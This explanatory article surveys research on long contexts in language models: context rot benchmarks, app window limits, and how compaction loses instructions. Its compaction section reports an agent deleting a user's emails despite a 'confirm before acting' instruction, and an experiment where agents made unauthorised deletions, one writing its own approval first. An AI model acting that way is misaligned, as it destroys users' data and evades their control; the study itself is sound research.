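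| Instruction | Limit | Scoring | Correct, of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number | 16 tokens | Exactly one number | 342 (31.7%) |
| Only the number | 16 tokens | Last number | 355 (32.9%) |
| Only the number | 512 tokens | Last number | 550 (50.9%) |
| Write out the steps | 512 tokens | Last number | 950 (88.0%) |

Nearly all of the gain from a higher token limit came from four models that wrote out their reasoning even though the instruction asked for only the number. The most extreme case was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored zero because the original limit cut off all 60 of its replies, but got all 60 right with 512 tokens. Its zero reflects a failure to follow the required format, not poor memory.

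The four models don't account for the whole effect, however. The other 14 scored 39% in the original test and 85% with written steps. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, got 56 of 60 right without writing anything down, so strong models can do a few steps internally.

Replacing a value was also much easier than calculating one. When each update gave someone a new colour, location or status, the models got 90% right. Changing Friday to Saturday is this kind of update.

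### Memory tests designed for people

Other researchers have given models the n-back test, a standard psychological test in which people see a series of items and say whether each one matches the item n steps earlier. In a 2-back test with the letters K, T, K, the second K is a match. The test is demanding because people have to remember a new item and drop an old one at every step. Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) gave ChatGPT verbal and spatial versions and found that it did worse as n grew, as people do. Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the spatial version to models of various sizes and found that even large ones struggled.

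Such scores may be related to performance in conversation. Hou and colleagues cite a study of nine open models in which 3-back accuracy correlated at 0.72 with success in dialogue games, though its authors called such links speculative.

Span tests measure how many items a person can remember, often while doing something else, such as judging whether sums are correct. de Langis et al. (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found that models beat typical human scores on most working-memory tests. But this didn't come with better attentional control, which people need to suppress an automatic response, or better flexibility, which they need to adapt when the rules change. Similarly, Qian et al. (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, found that models that remembered well were not better at forgetting on request.

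If the list of words is still in the input, a span test mostly requires copying. An n-back test requires the model to find the right position in a series of similar items, which is hard even when every item is still in the input.

### Is a context window a working memory?

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA, 2023), by Sumers, Yao and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to define working memory for language models. It defines the term as the information active in an agent's current decision: new input, goals, intermediate results and anything retrieved from long-term memory. Long-term memory holds past events, facts and skills, which include the model's weights. The agent's program keeps working memory between model calls and builds the input for each call from it. The text in the context window is therefore a copy of part of working memory, made for one call, whereas Anthropic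 and many developers use "working memory" to mean the context window itself.

This definition fits the systems in the earlier cases well. A booking system's form counts as working memory, and so does the block of notes that MemGPT edits. But the definition describes what the store is for and doesn't imply that the store behaves like a person's working memory.

The context window is vastly larger than human working memory, and its text stays fully visible, while a person has to remember what was said. Visible text also helps people: Hou and colleagues cite research in which adults found a chain of sums much harder when they had to remember the numbers than when they could read them off a screen. A model may not keep a running state at all. Hou and colleagues also cite experiments in which three open models read about objects moving between boxes and seemed to gather the relevant moves only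 when they reached the question.

The model doesn't remove anything either. A low attention score can bring an entry's weight close to zero, so *Learning to Forget* (2026) slightly overstates the limit when it says that standard attention has no way to shut out selected entries in the key-value cache. But the entry stays in the cache and can get more weight at the next token. Only the surrounding program removes text, by truncation or compaction, and it usually chooses by age or through a summary rather than by whether a value is still current.

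Finally, a model can write information down instead of holding it in mind, which nearly tripled the score in Hou and colleagues' test. Such a score doesn't measure the model's memory, just as a test taken with a notepad wouldn't measure a person's memory.

The comparison is therefore useful for understanding control, though misleading about capacity. Wang and Sun propose resistance to interference as a measure of a model's working memory, and it does capture something that window size misses. But in people, a large working memory and good resistance to interference tend to go together, whereas a model can have a large window and still resist interference poorly. The older idea that fits best is the central executive's job of replacing old information with new. A model has no separate part for this, so a million-token window or a high span score is poor evidence that a chatbot will book the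 table for Saturday after the user changes the day.

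## Context Rot: the full chat history against only the relevant messages

The overwritten-value test fills the window with old values of the same few things. An ordinary long chat also has some outdated facts, but most of its text is irrelevant to the latest question. By the time the user writes "Good, book it", the conversation about the dinner in Leeds may include an hour of talk about parking and trains. If irrelevant text makes replies worse, a chatbot that rereads the whole transcript at every turn will give worse replies as the conversation grows, even with plenty of room left in the window.

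Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models for this decline, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells a database that finds the passages relevant to a question, so that a model doesn't have to read everything, and it therefore gains if people believe that models handle long inputs badly. But it published its code, and researchers without this commercial interest have studied the same problem before and since.

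### The same question with 113,000 tokens and with 300

Chroma's conversational experiment uses questions from *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well chatbots remember what a user has told them. Each of its 500 questions depends on facts that the user mentioned in one to six earlier conversations. A language model wrote these conversations and people edited them. The simulated user reveals facts in passing, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. Wu, Wang and colleagues inserted the conversations among unrelated ones to make a history of about 50 conversations and 115,000 tokens. The model being tested receives this history as a single text, so the test works much like one very long chat.

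Chroma kept three types of question. Knowledge-update questions ask about a fact that has changed, multi-session questions require facts from several conversations, and temporal questions involve dates and intervals. After Chroma removed 38 ambiguous or unanswerable questions, 306 remained. Each model answered every question once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens.

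Every model did much better with the short input. The gap was widest for the Claude models, mainly because they often declined to answer when they had the full history. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined so often that they did worse on the full histories than older Claude models. The scoring treats declining to answer the same as a wrong answer, though a user would probably prefer it.

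The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models had the same kind of gap. Reasoning before answering raised scores with both inputs but didn't close the gap. With both inputs, models that didn't reason did best on knowledge updates, then multi-session questions, then temporal ones. With reasoning, the last two changed places for both. Knowledge updates may have been easiest because no question draws on more than six conversations, so a fact can change only a few times. By contrast, Wang and Sun's models had to handle up to 400 values per key.

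Chroma plots its scores in charts, but Wu and colleagues give exact figures for a similar, earlier comparison with older models. Their short input was longer than Chroma's because it included the complete conversations that contained the evidence. In the last two columns, the model wrote notes on what it had read before answering.

| Model | Relevant conversations | Full history | Relevant, with notes | Full, with notes |
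|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 60.6% | 92.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 33.4% | 84.8% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 45.4% | 71.0% | 42.0% |
| Phi-3 14B | 70.2% | 38.0% | 72.2% | 34.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini 4B | 66.0% | 34.2% | 65.2% | 32.4% |

All five models lost at least 25 points. The larger Llama lost the most and ended up behind the smaller one. With the full history, notes slightly improved GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered that of the other four. In a check on 97 of the questions, GPT-4o read histories a tenth as long and answered 91.8% correctly, so a history of moderate length did little harm to its accuracy.

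In both studies, the short input is better than a chatbot could count on, because people had marked where the evidence was and Chroma adjusted some of the extracts by hand. A real system has to find the relevant messages itself and will miss some. The gap in performance between the full history and the short input is therefore closer to the most a retrieval system could gain than to what Chroma's database would deliver.

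### Loose wording, distractors and repeated words

Chroma's other tests extend the "needle in a haystack" test, in which researchers hide a sentence in a long text and ask the model about it. Models answer almost perfectly when the question repeats the words of the hidden sentence. Chroma wrote eight hidden sentences for each of two questions, some close to the question's wording and some only loosely related. The stronger models found both kinds in short texts, but as the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the loosely related ones.

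Distractors are passages on the same topic that don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the speaker got from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The distractors included advice from a professor and advice that the speaker used to think best, "but not anymore". The second is an outdated value, like those in Wang and Sun's streams. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with the length of the text. Claude models tended to say that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often.

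All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when it left the essays intact. It remains unclear why, since a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay.

In the last test, models had to copy a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one slightly different word among the repetitions, such as "apples" among repetitions of "apple". Errors increased with length in every model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced unrelated text, and Qwen3-8B's output included text about needing a break and maybe going to the beach. The output grows with the input, so the test measures long writing as much as long reading. Chroma had also turned the models' reasoning off or set it to its minimum.

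### Length or competing text

Several later studies also find that scores fall with length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points, though Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 and one model lost nothing. Much of the decline came from invented answers about things the documents never mentioned. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from material in their input, reports that all its models scored lower as length increased and that extra reasoning helped more at the longer lengths.

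A longer input usually also contains more text that resembles the answer, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of length from the effect of similar text. Studies that did separate them found a much smaller effect of length. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) describes a test in which models handled many small items in one request. Padding each item with noise more than doubled the length of the input but barely changed the success rate, while adding more items lowered it.

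In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid the statement "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of up to 32,768 tokens and asked five small open models for the code. With neutral filler, such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly at every length from 8,000 tokens up. When the filler consisted of similar statements about other codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

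The second result is less impressive than it looks. Liu drew the names in the competing statements at random from 51 nouns, so some statements gave a different code for the river. Texts of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 such statements on average. Nothing in the text marks the right code, so even a careful human reader could only guess. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens that contained no other code for the river, the models were right at least 97% of the time, although the other statements had the same form. Neutral text did little harm in this test, but the search was easy because the question repeats the hidden sentence almost word for word. The models in Chroma's tests declined most when the question and the hidden sentence were worded differently.

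For agents, the number of steps may matter more than the amount of text. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in ordinary runs and 0.67 in runs padded with extra text. The decline was steeper when the researchers shortened the context, with a factor of 0.50. Text that looks irrelevant may contain something a later step needs. Laban and colleagues' conversations, which mostly stayed below 8,000 tokens, also show that a short chat can go wrong.

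### Attention spread over more tokens

Chroma offers no mechanism for the decline. The usual explanation is that unrelated text draws attention away from the relevant part, much as old values do in the overwritten-value test. The same formula applies, with the number of unrelated tokens in place of the number of old values. The margin, by which the relevant token outscores each of the others, is usually much larger here, and the token's share of the attention depends heavily on it:

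| Rest of the input | Margin | Share of the relevant token |
|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated tokens | 10 | 99% |
| 113,000 unrelated tokens | 10 | 16% |
| 113,000 unrelated tokens | 15 | 97% |
| The same, plus one equally good match | 15 | 49% |
| The same, plus five equally good matches | 15 | 17% |

When the relevant token is a clear match, 113,000 unrelated tokens barely reduce its share of attention, but a single competing token halves it. When the match is weaker, the unrelated tokens alone are enough to take most of the attention. That would explain why Liu found that length barely affected performance in an exact search, while Chroma found a steep drop for loosely worded questions.

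Liu's measurements partly support this account. Over 126,473 trials, the share of attention on the hidden statement explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how far the models' confidence in the right answer fell, while length explained at most 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B held up until that share dropped to about 0.35, roughly half its normal level, and then got worse quickly. These are correlations because Liu didn't change the attention, unlike Guo and colleagues in their experiment on outdated values.

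### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and others, made the position of a fact in the input the best-known cause of such failures. The researchers gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Bianchi, Aslan and Saito (2026), in *DIALONG*, summarise the result as a U-shaped curve, in which models used information well at the beginning and end of the input but struggled with the middle. Most of a chatbot's conversation falls in the middle of its input.

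By 2025 the effect had largely disappeared for simple searches. Chroma placed its hidden sentences at 11 positions and found no notable difference between them. Position still mattered in harder tasks, such as Laban and colleagues' summaries. In the copying test, models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came early. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, asked seven models about the same charts and screenshots at four points in a growing conversation, the last of them after compaction. Accuracy didn't fall along a single curve, so a model's score at one point is a poor guide to its score at another.

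Another possible explanation is that models see few long examples in training, so they learn little about linking passages that are far apart. The evidence for this is indirect. Liu repeated an earlier experiment that hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the position numbers, so the model saw a short text with a huge gap in it. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, but it didn't fall when the same filler was left visible. Liu attributes the loss to gaps that never occur in training. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that length itself does harm, but it suggests that models handle distances poorly when they haven't been trained on them. The Qwen models in Chroma's study may have had a related problem, because Chroma extended their windows from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens with a method that adjusts how the model encodes positions.

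### Scores from 2026

The 2025 results describe models that the companies have since replaced. A recent paper may also test old models. *DIALONG*, which appeared in October 2026, tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but calls them the latest models. Its 100 conversations average about 3,700 tokens, and the task is to judge 40 statements about them as true or false. Both models did well as long as the conversation fitted in the window. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers joined conversations together until the beginning dropped out of the window, but that drop shows the effect of truncation rather than context rot.

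Unusually, the test includes people. In a small number of trials, paid workers judged between 86% and 95% of the statements correctly. Longer conversations took them more time but didn't lower their accuracy. The workers could look back at the text, so the trials didn't test their working memory either.

*LongSocialBench* (2026) gives scores for newer models. It tests six abilities on long online discussions, with the whole thread in the window.

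| Model | Answers directly | Reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 58.3 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.0 | 39.9 |

These scores leave a lot of room for improvement, but we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from length without a version that supplies only the relevant posts.

*OmniMemBench* (2026) comes closer to Chroma's comparison. Its histories contain images, audio and video as well as text, and its 128,000-token version has 1,453 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the full history, while a simple retrieval system passed on only its search results.

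| Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | Simple retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.0% | 59.4% |
| Looking up a single fact | 81.6% | 98.0% |
| Summarising | 64.2% | 20.5% |

For single facts, the result agrees with Chroma's. For summaries, reading the full history works far better, because the relevant material is scattered through it and a search finds only some of it. The advantage also depends on the model, since two weaker Qwen models did worse overall with the full history than the retrieval system did.

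Open models still do badly on LongMemEval. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), four of them answered between 19.2% and 38.0% of the questions correctly with the full history. All four improved, to between 41.6% and 57.6%, with a strategy that combined several ways of selecting text. With only the most recent text, three of the models scored between 7.6% and 16.0%, as expected when the evidence can be anywhere in the history. The fourth, Mistral, scored 66.4%, its best result, which is hard to explain unless its "recent" text covered much more of the history.

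All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better. GPT 5.6 Sol, the most recent model compared so far, still did better in Belcak and colleagues' tests when it read selected parts of the input instead of all of it.

### The advertised window, the app's window and the reliable length

A chatbot with a million-token window might forget something after fifty messages because of context rot, or because the app sends the model far less text than it can read. For the GPT-5.5 generation, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed a window of 27,000 tokens for free ChatGPT users in June 2026, or about 12 pages of input. Another OpenAI page, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, listed 16,000. Instructions, stored memories and the reply take up part of this space. The table gives the limits for ChatGPT in September, as collected in AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and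 Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), and the limits Google listed for Gemini in May. AI Toolbox sells a browser extension that shows users how full their window is.

| App and plan | Window in tokens |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, fast model | 27,000 |
| ChatGPT Plus, fast model | 54,000 |
| ChatGPT Plus, reasoning model | 256,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro, reasoning model | 400,000 |
| Gemini without a paid plan | 32,000 |
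| Gemini with AI Plus | 128,000 |
| Gemini with AI Pro or Ultra | 1,000,000 |

At 500 tokens per exchange, 27,000 tokens hold at most 54 exchanges. The average history in Chroma's experiment would not fit in the context window of ChatGPT's fast models on the Plus plan, so the app would drop or shorten more than half of it before context rot became an issue. According to AI Toolbox, ChatGPT usually drops the earliest messages without telling the user.

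The June 2026 complaints about Gemini came from people who believed they had the million-token window. One user quoted by Simons wrote that the app could take in a huge file with the first message, but then kept only about 16,000 tokens of the conversation, or 25 to 30 messages. Simons asked Google about the difference between the two windows, but the article includes no answer. In July a Google vice-president, Josh Woodward, asked users what Gemini still did badly and responded to the ten most common requests. The context window isn't among the requests listed in Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026). Google's help page describes the window mainly as a limit on how much Gemini can read from uploaded files. It warns that answers may miss details if the content exceeds the limit, but doesn't explain what happens to older messages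 in a long chat.

The reliable length is harder to determine because it depends on the task. LongMemEval's histories fit within GPT-4o's window of 128,000 tokens, yet the model lost 26 points on them. In *Gemini 3.1 pro context window not realistic*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the model makes many more errors past 200,000 tokens and is close to useless beyond 500,000 to 600,000. But in *1M Token Context?*, on the same forum, a user who had written long stories with Gemini reported that it could still quote early messages at more than 500,000 tokens. Both may be correct, since remembering a phrase from a story is easier than getting everything right.

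The second user had used Google AI Studio, a developer tool that displays the number of tokens in use. In the Gemini app, the same kind of story lost whole plotlines at 150,000 to 200,000 tokens. If the model was the same in both places, the app must have been cutting or condensing the conversation, because the model could evidently handle more. This is one person's account, without a controlled comparison, but moving a long chat to a tool that is certain to send the model the full transcript is a sensible way to tell a small window from context rot.

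## The deleted emails: what is lost when a conversation is summarised

Compaction removes a lot of irrelevant text, but it can also remove an instruction that still applies. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue posted on X that she had told her AI agent, the open-source assistant OpenClaw, to "confirm before acting", and had then watched it quickly delete emails from her inbox. Business Insider's headline that day described Yue as Meta's AI alignment director and quoted her as saying "I had to RUN to my Mac mini".

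Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write that the agent reportedly began deleting emails after the large inbox triggered compaction. It's plausible that the summary dropped Yue's instruction, but one user's account can't establish this. Wang and colleagues therefore built an experiment to test whether compaction can cause this kind of failure.

### Compaction step by step

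Most programs compact a conversation before the window is completely full, because the model that writes the summary has to read the conversation first. Wang and colleagues write the trigger as

length of the history ≥ α × context window

where α is a share that the developer chooses. With a window of 128,000 tokens and a share of 80%, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens.

The program then asks a model for a summary. Pi, a programming agent whose summarising prompt OpenClaw also uses, sends this as a separate request, with its own instructions telling the model that it is a summarising assistant and must not continue the conversation. The summary must use fixed headings for the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. Anthropic's default prompt asks more loosely for anything that would help to continue the task, such as the current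 state and next steps, and doesn't mention constraints.

Some programs keep the latest messages word for word alongside the summary. According to Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), Pi keeps about 20,000 tokens by default, usually the last 5 to 20 turns of programming work. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, replaces the history with a summary.

Suppose a chatbot that works like Pi is handling the dinner in Leeds. Its instructions take 2,000 tokens and each exchange takes 500. In the first message, the user asked to see the price before booking, and has since talked about other things. The 201st exchange brings the total to 102,500 tokens, just over the threshold.

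| Part of the input | Before compaction | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Full text, 2,000 tokens | Full text, 2,000 tokens |
| Exchanges 1–161 | Full text with the price condition, 80,500 tokens | Summary, 600 tokens: Saturday dinner for five at the Lebanese restaurant in Leeds, one vegan; next step: book the table |
| Exchanges 162–201 | Full text, 20,000 tokens | Full text, 20,000 tokens |
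| Total | 102,500 tokens | 22,600 tokens |

If the user now writes "Good, book it", the model receives the right-hand column and the new message. This input looks complete, so the model's next step is to book the table. The model also has to process the 40 recent exchanges again, because the text before them has changed and their part of the key-value cache is no longer valid.

After another 160 exchanges the conversation reaches the threshold again, and the program summarises the old summary together with exchanges 162 to 321. Many programs keep the complete history on disk and could summarise that instead, but this is slow and expensive. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Context Compaction Theory* that a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes.

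### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. A simulated user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a function for deleting emails, and this instruction was the only restriction on using it. The user then sent only messages such as "Keep going", none of which approved a deletion.

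When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it with Pi's prompt, and the agent continued from the summary. The researchers generated 20 summaries and continued each with five differently worded messages, making 100 sessions.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

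The summaries included the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). In one session, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten when the user prompted it to continue.

Restating the instruction more than halved the failures but didn't end them. In one session the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time. The agent was still working from the same summaries, and some of them conflicted with the restated instruction by presenting deletion as the task.

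The hundred sessions share 20 starting points, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. The "0 of 100" before compaction comes from only 20 separate runs, none with a deletion. If the agent broke the rule in 10% of runs even without compaction, 20 clean runs would still happen about 12% of the time. At a rate of 30%, they would happen less than 0.1% of the time, so the increase after compaction is unlikely to be chance. The experiment tested only one mid-sized model, and a stronger one might have asked before deleting anything.

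### How often side constraints survive

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues built ConPact, a test with 15 side constraints of five kinds. Some restrict actions, such as sending emails, and some restrict what information the system may reveal. Others set a procedure (such as searching the web before every answer), a preference (such as metric units) or a format (such as bullet points).

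The researchers added each constraint to the first user message of 50 transcripts in each of three settings: an agent using tools, a research task and an ordinary chat. Most transcripts were about 100,000 tokens long. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the compacted text still contained the constraint, and it agreed with a human on all 50 cases that both checked.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
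|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
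| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 24 figures average 17%, the number Wang and colleagues report, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.4 mini kept 50% on average, even though its transcripts were more than twice as long, while the other methods kept 6%. Keeping only the last five turns was bound to fail because the constraint was in the first message.

Chat was the hardest setting, with an average of 5%. Each chat transcript joined about 128 real conversations, with 257 user messages on average, and the summary had to cover them all in around 500 tokens. Few real chats change subject that often, so 5% is probably too pessimistic for one long conversation about a single project.

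Constraints survived better in shorter transcripts. At 10,000 tokens, the best method kept about 90% of them in the tool-use setting. Constraints that appeared later in the transcript also survived more often. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, 36% of constraints in the first message survived, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues suggest that a constraint is easier to pick up when it is close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end.

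Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive summarisation. In the tool-use setting with Anthropic's prompt, calling something an important constraint and saying that it applies for the rest of the session raised the share of constraints that gpt-oss-120b kept from 9% to 24%. Repeating the constraint also helped, though the benefit levelled off at about 30 repetitions. Adding a sentence to the summarising prompt to ask for every user constraint raised retention in chat from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3.

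### Keeping constraints outside the summary

A much more effective method stores the constraints in a separate list instead of summarising them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives, along with the chatbot's previous reply to help it interpret phrases like "do that from now on". If the message contains a lasting instruction, the model adds it to the list. After compaction, the program adds the list after the summary. The list contained 90% of the constraints in chat, 94% in tool use and 95% in research.

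Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model then followed the constraints. They asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between a reply that followed the constraint and one that broke it, so guessing would score about 50%.

| What the model received | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript without the constraint | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| Full transcript with the constraint | 65% | 71% | 59% |
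| Summary only | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Summary and separate list | 96% | 96% | 93% |

The list did far better than the complete transcript. In chat, keeping a constraint in the input, but a hundred thousand tokens back, raised the score by only eight points. Compaction is therefore not the only reason models break old rules, and a larger window wouldn't solve the problem for this model.

The program adds new constraints to the list and skips duplicates, but the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe has no step for removing a constraint. If the user finally writes "Fine, delete them", the list still contains the instruction not to act. The model then has to work out that the newer message takes priority, much as it has to choose between Friday and Saturday.

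### Why some loss is unavoidable

A summary is shorter than the conversation, so different conversations must sometimes produce the same summary. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, put the argument in one line. If H₁ and H₂ are different histories and C is the method of compaction, there can be cases where

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

Suppose that in H₁ the user asked to see the price before booking, and in H₂ the user didn't. Both conversations are summarised as "Saturday dinner for five at the Lebanese restaurant, one vegan; next step: book the table". When the user writes "Good, book it", the model should show the price in the first case and make the booking in the second. But its input is the same in both cases, so even a more intelligent model could not tell them apart. It could ask about the price every time, which would be safe but tiresome.

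Tirmazi and colleagues measure how long a summary has to be by comparing compaction to a problem in which Alice knows the conversation and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from that message alone. The shortest summary from which a given set of questions can be answered at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob answer them at that rate.

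Mathematicians have already worked out that length for many kinds of question. Suppose an agent has listed the N software packages that a project uses, and the user may later ask about any of the U packages that exist. To be right every time, the summary must fix the whole list, which takes at least

N × log₂(U / N) bits

For 100 packages out of a million, that is about 1,330 bits. No cleverer wording can make the summary shorter than this.

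Real summaries can fall far short of what is possible. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to answer whether an item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were barely better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a data structure that stores a set compactly but gives some false alarms, did much better. A control experiment confirmed that the errors came from compaction. Few users would ask a chatbot to do this task.

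In *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction*, Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026) found a case in which two different messages produce the same note. A customer called Taylor Lin writes in English, "I was exhausted". The assistant keeps only a Spanish note, and Spanish requires either *agotado*, for a man, or *agotada*, for a woman. If the note contains *agotada*, a later reader can't tell whether the customer stated a gender or the assistant guessed it. Across five models and five languages, the models could report 90% of stated details of this kind when they had the original message, but only 34% without it.

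To fix this, while the original is still available, the writer records whether the customer has given a gender. It uses the double form *agotado/a* if they haven't, so the reader can take a single form as a stated fact. With Gemma 4 31B, this raised the share of recovered details from 24% to 85%.

The mathematics rules out a summary that can answer every possible question about a long conversation, but it doesn't explain the loss of the price condition. A ten-word condition would fit easily in any summary. The summariser drops it because it has to predict what will matter later, and a side constraint looks unimportant next to the task.

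### When summaries are summarised again

Each later compaction works on the output of the earlier ones, as in MemGPT's recursive summaries, so by itself it can lose more information but cannot recover any. Codex shows users a warning that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) measured what is lost when a conversation is compacted. They placed 20 project decisions in a conversation of 88 turns, each mentioned once in passing. One was that failed requests should be retried seven times rather than the usual three. They then compacted the conversation three times, with more work in between.

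| Rounds of compaction | Total reduction in length | Decisions preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% |

The second round only halved the length again, but it removed almost a third of the remaining decisions. The 91% after one round is much higher than most of ConPact's figures, but this conversation had only 23,000 characters, or roughly 6,000 tokens. The ConPact summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the transcripts.

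The model carried on confidently after losing the decisions, but it behaved differently when the researchers asked it directly for lost facts. After compressing 2,000 facts about drugs into one summary, it answered 40% of the questions correctly and said that it lacked the information for the rest. The 40% is hard to believe, because the summary had about 3,000 characters and 800 facts would have needed some 44,000. Still, a question about a missing fact can reveal the gap. People don't normally ask the model about a rule it is supposed to be following, so the loss of a rule can go unnoticed.

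In *Why did Claude suddenly forget what had happened in a long chat?*, EshAlora (2026), a Claude user, describes playing a thriller with Claude models since early August in a single chat of more than 6,000 messages. The app compacted the chat at least six times. After a compaction on 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 continued the current scene but lacked information about what had happened a few scenes earlier, and it filled one gap with a wrong guess.

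The data EshAlora exported from the app suggests why even recent scenes disappeared. In the four compactions up to 23 September, the app kept none of the latest messages word for word, whereas Pi would have kept some. The model received a summary and a note that the full conversation was in a file it could read. After the compaction on 29 September, that file contained nothing from before the compaction. Claude also tried a tool that reads past chats, but the tool was reportedly blocked because a safety filter had flagged the conversation. In the end, EshAlora retold the important events.

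This is one person's account, and part of it relies on the models' descriptions of their tools. EshAlora doesn't know whether the flag or a recent redesign of the app made the file start so late. In another chat without a flag, the file started at the first message.

### Frequent compaction with little loss of accuracy

Belcak and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, reached a much more favourable conclusion about compaction. They compared three ways of running the same agent:

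- With full-history accumulation, the agent keeps every action and result in one growing conversation.
- With end-of-conversation compaction, it writes a summary when the conversation reaches a threshold, then starts afresh with the original task and the summary.
- With single-action compaction, it does this after every action.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol were tested on six benchmarks of long tasks. Three involve programming or command-line work, and FRAMES requires searching Wikipedia. In τ²-bench the agent serves a simulated customer, and BFCLv3 tests how well it uses software tools over several user messages. The table compares keeping the full history with compacting it at 12,000 tokens, in a window limited to 16,000.

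| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full history | Opus 4.5, compaction | GPT 5.6 Sol, full history | GPT 5.6 Sol, compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.3% | 64.3% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 48.3% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| FRAMES | 81.0% | 79.6% | 90.2% | 87.1% |
| τ²-bench | 79.3% | 79.3% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| BFCLv3 | 62.0% | 61.5% | 39.5% | 39.0% |

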